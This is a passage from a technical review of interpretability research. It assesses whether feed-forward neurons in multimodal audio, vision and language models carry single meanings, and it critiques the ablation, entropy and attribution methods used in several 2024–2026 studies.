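A stricter test could resemble one used for audio. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran recordings and text descriptions through three models separately, so that attention could not copy information between the recordings and the text. For each label, such as "angry", they listed the neurons whose average activation was highest compared with other labels, once for recordings and once for descriptions. They then counted the neurons that appeared on both lists.

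Recordings and descriptions with matching labels shared more neurons than mismatched pairs, such as an angry voice and the description of a happy speaker. The difference was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and task where the researchers could test it. Neurons that are active for every recording and every description cannot explain this difference.

Lin et al. also changed the shared neurons' activations while a model processed a recording, using a direction calculated from text alone. For 42 of 72 combinations of model and label, this made the model choose the intended label significantly more often than changing random neurons did. When they steered Qwen2.5-Omni towards "happy", it gave that answer for every silent recording, compared with 20 percent without steering and 45 percent with the best random set of neurons. In two of the three models, setting the shared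 neurons to zero reduced performance on the matching task before it affected unrelated tasks.

The overlap was far from complete, however. In one of the models, 9 to 13 percent of the neurons on either list were on both. At 12.5 percent, two lists of 100 neurons share about 22, so most of the neurons that best distinguish a sound are not among those that best distinguish its description. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, a 2026 study of models that match images with text, likewise found that the concepts it extracted tended to activate for only images or only text. Lin and colleagues changed whole sets of neurons at a time, so their results don't show whether any single neuron carries the same concept in sound and text.

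## How well has the single-meaning assumption been tested in large multimodal models?

Researchers have found sets of neurons in large multimodal models that matter for one kind of image, one kind of input or one emotion. In most of these experiments, they switch off hundreds or thousands of neurons together and measure performance on a task. The results could be the same even if every neuron in the set had several meanings, so these experiments are weak tests of whether one neuron represents one concept.

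Some researchers use neurons as convenient units while accepting that they may be polysemantic. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, cite Geva et al. for the idea that a neuron writes content into the residual stream, and Bricken et al. for the view that learned features are more stable units than neurons. They study neurons anyway, partly because this doesn't require training a second network. They warn that a highly active neuron may be polysemantic, or may write information that later attention layers filter out.

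To reduce this problem, Wang and colleagues first look for the attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) that matter most for a task. They then measure how much each neuron's contribution to the right answer falls when they disrupt one of these heads:

score = Σ wₕ · average of max(0, c − cₕ)

Here c is the neuron's normal contribution, cₕ is its contribution with head h disrupted, and wₕ is the head's share of the total importance. The researchers used the same images for four tasks: answering questions, reading text, writing captions and matching images with text. Neurons that mattered for several tasks were more important than those that mattered for only one. However, the score can't distinguish a neuron for dogs, which could help with all four tasks, from a neuron with four unrelated functions.

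### Neurons that fire mostly in one domain

Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, looked for neurons that specialise in one of five domains: common scenes, medicine, documents, driving and remote sensing (images of the ground from above). They studied LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, two vision-language models with the same 7-billion-parameter language model. For each domain i, they measured pᵢ, the share of tokens on which a neuron's activation was above zero. They then rescaled the five shares to add up to one and calculated their entropy:

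qᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + … + p₅)

H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + … + q₅ ln q₅)

The entropy is highest, at 1.61, for a neuron that fires equally often in all five domains. A neuron that fires on 20 percent of remote-sensing tokens and 1 percent of tokens in each other domain has an entropy of 0.68. Huo and colleagues selected the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, then used a threshold on pᵢ to decide which domains each neuron belonged to.

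They switched off each domain's neurons and tested the model on that domain. The table gives the results for neurons in the language model, which are the feed-forward neurons this report covers.

| Domain | LLaVA-NeXT, intact | LLaVA-NeXT, neurons off | InstructBLIP, intact | InstructBLIP, neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common scenes | 74.9 | 75.7 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| Medicine | 34.4 | 34.5 | 28.1 | 32.6 |
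| Driving | 20.6 | 24.2 | 20.6 | 24.2 |
| Remote sensing | 42.5 | 41.0 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Documents | 59.2 | 59.0 | 24.0 | 24.4 |

The largest drop was 1.5 points, and InstructBLIP's scores rose in every domain. When the researchers also switched off the selected neurons in the image encoder and the parts that connect it to the language model, the largest drop was 4.0 points, for remote sensing in LLaVA-NeXT. They concluded that the models don't make full use of domain-specific information. Alternatively, the selected neurons may never have been very important, or other neurons may carry the same information.

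Some of the changes may not result from switching off the neurons. LLaVA-NeXT's driving score also rose from 20.6 to 24.2 when the researchers switched off only the selected neurons in its projector, even though this changed the vectors in the last layer by 0.0 percent. The rise therefore probably comes from how the model's answers were generated or judged. Switching off the selected neurons in the language model changed those vectors by at most 0.10 percent, compared with 8 to 33 percent for random neurons from the whole system. The random sets included neurons in the image encoder, which had much larger effects in this model.

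*MMNeuron* cites neither Geva et al. nor Bricken et al. It cites both Dai et al. and Niu et al. for the claim that neurons preserve factual knowledge, although Niu et al. disputed that claim.

### Why a domain is not a meaning

Even if these neurons had large effects, firing mostly in one domain would be much weaker evidence of a single meaning than responding to one concept. Suppose one neuron fires on roofs, which make up 20 percent of the remote-sensing tokens. Another fires on rivers, car parks and questions about counting, which together also make up 20 percent. If both fire on 1 percent of tokens in each of the other domains, they have the same entropy, although the second neuron is clearly polysemantic.

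The score can also reject a neuron with a single meaning. A neuron for round shapes might respond to storage tanks in remote sensing, tumours in medicine, wheels in driving and the letter O in documents. It would have high entropy because round shapes occur in all four domains.

The datasets also differ in ways other than subject. For example, each driving question comes with several images, so a neuron that responds to question format could be mistaken for a driving neuron. Question format also mattered in Zhou et al.'s study.

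Entropy also doesn't depend on how often a neuron fires overall. If the neuron in the first example fired one hundredth as often in all five domains, its entropy would still be 0.68. A neuron that rarely fires can therefore get an excellent score while doing very little, which may help explain why switching these neurons off has small effects.

### Neurons for images, sound and text

*MINER* (Huang, Huo and colleagues, 2024) looks for neurons specific to one modality (a type of input such as images, video, sound or text). It cites Geva et al. for the idea that feed-forward layers hold knowledge, and Schwettmann et al. for neurons that represent the same concept across modalities. It does not cite Bricken et al.

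One study calculated five scores for each neuron and modality: how often the neuron's activation was positive, its average, its maximum, and two averages that gave more weight to tokens with more attention. The researchers combined these scores, added them up over many examples, and used the totals to select about 2 percent of the model's neurons.

However, "modality-specific" is a misleading name for these neurons, because the selection doesn't require them to be less active on other modalities. If neurons are ranked by average activation alone, one that averages 3 on both images and text would rank higher for images than one that averages 2 on images and 0 on text. The first neuron could appear on both lists, and the researchers acknowledge that the lists can overlap.

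Switching them off did lower the average score sharply, from 0.56 to 0.24 for Qwen2-VL, which handles images and video, and from 0.69 to 0.31 for Qwen2-Audio. Switching off 2 percent of neurons at random had no effect. But 0.24 and 0.31 are the lowest averages Huang and colleagues obtained when they varied which datasets they used to select the neurons. When they used all the datasets, the averages were 0.46 for Qwen2-VL and 0.41 for Qwen2-Audio.

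The selection method mattered just as much. Selecting neurons only by how often they fired, the statistic behind *MMNeuron*, left performance at 0.88 or 0.89 in one test, compared with 0.89 or 0.90 for random selection. Selecting them by a combination of average and maximum activation reduced it to 0.17 when the researchers put no limits on how many neurons came from each layer or modality, but left it above 0.80 with such limits.

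The large drops may also reflect general damage. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on MMLU, a text test with four options per question, fell from 0.40 to 0.01 or less with every set of selected neurons. A model that had lost all the relevant knowledge could still score about 0.25 by guessing, so this one had probably stopped giving usable answers. Random neurons are a weak control here, as in Schwettmann et al.'s ablations, and neurons as active as the selected ones would have been a better one.

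### A score that assumes one meaning

In *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Fang, Bi and colleagues build the single-meaning assumption into their neuron attribution score. They studied models that can produce both text and images, such as GILL, which passes a language model's final vectors to an image generator. They wanted to know which neurons help the model write the word "dog" and which help it draw a dog.

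For text, they start with a neuron's direct contribution to the score of word w:

c(w) = a(e_w·v)

A neuron's contribution to a word w, written c(w), is its activation times the static score that Geva et al. used in 2022. The researchers keep c(w) only if w is the word to which the neuron contributes most, and otherwise set it to zero. They describe this as a way to encourage "semantic specificity".

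Suppose a neuron's value has static scores of 2.1 for "horse", 2.0 for "dog" and 1.9 for "cow". The rule counts it as a neuron only for "horse", although its real effects on the three words are almost equal. A positive activation doesn't change the ranking of the words, so the rule assigns each neuron a single word without testing whether the neuron has a single meaning.

The final ranking is a little less strict. It converts this contribution and the neuron's activation to shares of their totals over all neurons, then uses the larger share. A very active neuron can therefore rank highly for "dog" even if its top word is "horse".

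In one example, GILL produced the sentence "A girl is riding a horse." The method's highest-ranked neuron promoted "horse" and "horses", whereas a gradient-based method picked one that promoted "dog", "shark", "cat" and "bird". The first neuron matches the sentence better, but the method favours neurons whose top word is in the output, so this is weak evidence that the neuron responds only to horses.

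For images, Fang and colleagues used one tool to find the part of the picture that shows the dog and another to estimate how much each coordinate of the language model's final vector contributed to that part. A neuron's direct contribution is a(v·r), where r is the list of these estimates. They found that the most important neurons for writing a concept typically differed from those for drawing it.

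This counts against the idea that one neuron controls everything the model does with a concept. It doesn't show that the neurons are polysemantic, because the text output and the image generator may use different parts of the final vector. A neuron that responds only to dogs could still affect just the text or just the images.

Other researchers no longer try to match each concept with one neuron. *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, uses fuzzy set theory, in which something can belong partly to a set, to describe how several neurons contribute to a concept together. The method also covers concepts written with more than one token.

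### Neurons shared by text and vision models

If a language model and a vision-language model use the same neurons to solve mathematics problems, those neurons might represent mathematical concepts in both text and images. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by looking for neurons that noticeably affected a model's output on every problem in a set. They used written problems for the language models and geometry problems with diagrams for the vision-language models.

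Qwen2.5-Math 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B had 4,703 such neurons in common, or 74.5 percent of all the neurons on either list. The overlap in four other pairs of models ranged from 48 to 71.5 percent. However, Cui and colleagues use "neuron" for any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention layers. Feed-forward neurons made up only a small part of the overlap, and most of the shared neurons were in the attention layers' key matrices, which help determine where each token gets information from and are unrelated to the keys of feed-forward neurons.

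Some overlap is also likely because the models in each pair came from the same family, Qwen2.5 or Llama 3. If further training leaves most of a neuron's weights nearly unchanged, the neuron will probably stay important whether or not it has a clear meaning.

Setting the shared neurons to zero reduced all three tested vision-language models to a score of 0 on every benchmark. The researchers concluded that these neurons are necessary for multi-step inference and specific to it. It is reasonable to conclude that they are necessary, but not that they are specific, because the benchmarks included POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about what is in a picture. Guessing would get about half of these right. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's POPE score fell from 86.2 to 0, while removing the same number of random neurons from the same parts of the model lowered it only to 75.9. The shared neurons seem to be necessary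 for producing any usable answer.

Cui and colleagues also studied individual neurons by amplifying them and listing the words the model then wrote most often. Amplifying one feed-forward neuron in Qwen2.5-Math produced words such as "cube", "square" and "round". GPT-4o judged 96.3 percent of the shared neurons in this model, and 80.4 percent of those in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, to be related to mathematics. But the prompts were mathematics problems, so the models would have written many mathematical words anyway. Amplifying random neurons on the same prompts would show how much of the result comes from the prompts.

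### Anger in a voice and in a face

Emotions allow a stricter test, because researchers can select neurons using speech and test them on faces. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, using three models that accept text, images and sound. The emotions were anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral.

For each emotion, the researchers took 100 recordings and 100 photos that the model had classified correctly. They measured how often each neuron's gate value was positive for each emotion, assigned the neuron to the emotion with the highest frequency, and scored it by the gap between that frequency and the second-highest. They then selected the top 0.5 percent of all feed-forward neurons for each emotion, which would be about 2,300 neurons in a model with as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

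The table shows how much accuracy on the matching emotion changed, in percentage points, when the researchers switched these neurons off. They tested this on different examples from the ones they had used to select the neurons.

| Neurons selected using | Tested on | Gemma 4 12B | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Faces | −25.8 | −10.3 | −10.4 |
| Speech | Speech | −14.9 | −5.3 | −11.7 |
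| Speech | Faces | −18.1 | −5.3 | −7.2 |
| Faces | Speech | −8.5 | −4.1 | −7.3 |

Average accuracy on the other emotions changed by −0.7 to +2.5 points, and random sets of the same size changed overall accuracy by about one point at most. Increasing the selected neurons' gate values by half instead raised accuracy on the matching emotion in every case. This is good evidence that some neurons affect how the models classify the same emotion in both voices and faces.

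The effect is only partly shared between speech and faces. The neurons selected for an emotion in speech overlapped little with those selected for the same emotion in faces, though they overlapped more than neurons selected for two different emotions. The models were also poor at recognising emotions in speech, with accuracy between 27 and 37 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

These neurons may also represent the model's answer more than the emotion. The researchers used only examples that the model had classified correctly, so in every example of anger the model was about to answer "anger". Switching off neurons that make this answer more likely would lower accuracy on angry faces and reduce the number of other faces wrongly called angry.

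The results for Gemma fit this explanation. Accuracy on the matching emotion in faces fell by 25.8 points but rose by an average of 2.5 points on the four others, so overall accuracy fell by about 3 points. The researchers randomised the order of the options and asked the model to answer with a letter, so the neurons probably don't simply promote the word "anger". They acknowledge that neurons in the later layers may partly represent the choice of answer.

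### Control is concentrated, information is not

The same group separated these two possibilities in a study of cognitive impairment, *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They gave eight audio-language models recordings or transcripts of people describing a picture and asked whether each speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. Five of the models were reliable enough for the researchers to search for neurons.

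They selected the 0.5 percent of neurons whose gates differed most between the two groups in how often they were positive, making one set for "healthy" and one for "impaired". Repeating this for different combinations of model and input gave 24 sets. As a control, they compared each set with 20 random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer. For the eight sets with the largest effects, they also used random sets that matched the selected neurons' activity.

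Seven of the 24 sets, from three models, changed the answers significantly more than the random sets did. Switching off one set in Kimi-Audio changed the model's answer for 88 percent of the healthy speakers it had classified correctly, compared with 16 percent for random sets. Six of the eight sets also passed the comparison with equally active neurons, a much better control than the one in *MINER*.

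The researchers then asked whether the neurons helped the model recognise impairment or only made it more likely to give one of the answers. Suppose the log-odds of "impaired" for three speakers are −1.5, −1 and −0.5, so the model calls all of them healthy. Adding 2 to each gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the model now calls all of them impaired but still ranks them in the same order.

For the four most influential sets of neurons, adding the same number to every speaker's log-odds explained 61 to 91 percent of the effect. The model's ability to rank impaired speakers above healthy ones barely changed for two of these sets and fell slightly for the other two. The neurons had their largest effects while the model was reading the question and the answer options, and these effects were weaker when the options had numbers instead of letters. A label such as "cognitive impairment neuron" would therefore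 be misleading.

Finally, Zhao and colleagues tested where the model holds information about impairment. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of different sets of neurons and measured each classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random impaired speaker above a random healthy one. Classifiers trained on the selected neurons reached 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. But classifiers trained on equally large random sets of neurons did about as well, and one that used only the words in the transcript reached 0.91.

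With eight neurons, the selected ones had an average advantage of 0.118 over random ones. With 32, the advantage was 0.041, and with a few hundred it had mostly disappeared. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study therefore gives strong evidence both that a small share of neurons can control an answer and that information about the concept is not localised in them.

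The controls make this the most careful of these experiments, but it tests sets of neurons rather than single ones. The researchers describe the sets as having disproportionate influence, not as containing neurons that are each indispensable. An "impaired" neuron might respond to pauses, to a particular word or to several unrelated things that differ between the two groups.

### Comparing neurons with learned features

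Other researchers have studied learned features instead of neurons in multimodal models. Wang and colleagues cite Pach et al. (2025) and Lim et al. (2025), who used sparse autoencoders to find features that are more monosemantic in visual or vision-language representations. Another example is Templeton et al.'s Golden Gate Bridge feature, which came from the residual stream.

The choice of layer determines what such work can show. Features from an image encoder, which processes only images, can't show whether neurons in the language model respond to the same concept in images and text. Features from the residual stream cover both images and text, but they combine the outputs of many layers and don't correspond directly to the neurons in any one layer.

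A comparison also needs a measure that works for images. A monosemanticity score expresses how closely the images that activate a unit resemble each other. One way to calculate it is to have a separate vision model measure the similarity, sᵢⱼ, of every pair of images, then take an average that gives more weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate the unit:

M = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

Suppose there are two photos of zebras and two of fences. Photos of the same thing have a similarity of 0.8, and photos of different things have a similarity of 0.1. A unit that responds only to the zebras scores 0.80, and one that responds equally to all four photos scores 0.33. A unit with an activation of 1 for the zebras and 0.2 for the fences scores 0.50, because the score takes weak activations into account.

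However, the similarity score favours narrow units, because photos of zebras drinking resemble each other more than photos of zebras in general. It could also be low for CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, because a spider and the written word "spider" look nothing alike. Researchers would need to compare units that are active about equally often, and also calculate the score for a randomly initialised network.

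The studies of domains, modalities and emotions compared neurons with other neurons, not with learned features. A direct comparison would require training a transcoder on one feed-forward layer of a vision-language model, using both image patches and text tokens. Researchers could then describe each neuron and each transcoder feature from images alone and test that description on text alone, treating a gated neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

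Researchers would also have to change one unit at a time. If a neuron represents zebras, suppressing it should make the model worse at describing photos of zebras and at answering written questions about them, with little effect on other animals or unrelated text. Because several neurons may carry the same information, researchers would also need to suppress groups of them. Running the same test on the closest transcoder feature would show whether that feature is a better unit than the neuron or mostly a copy of it, as many features turned out to be in text-only comparisons.
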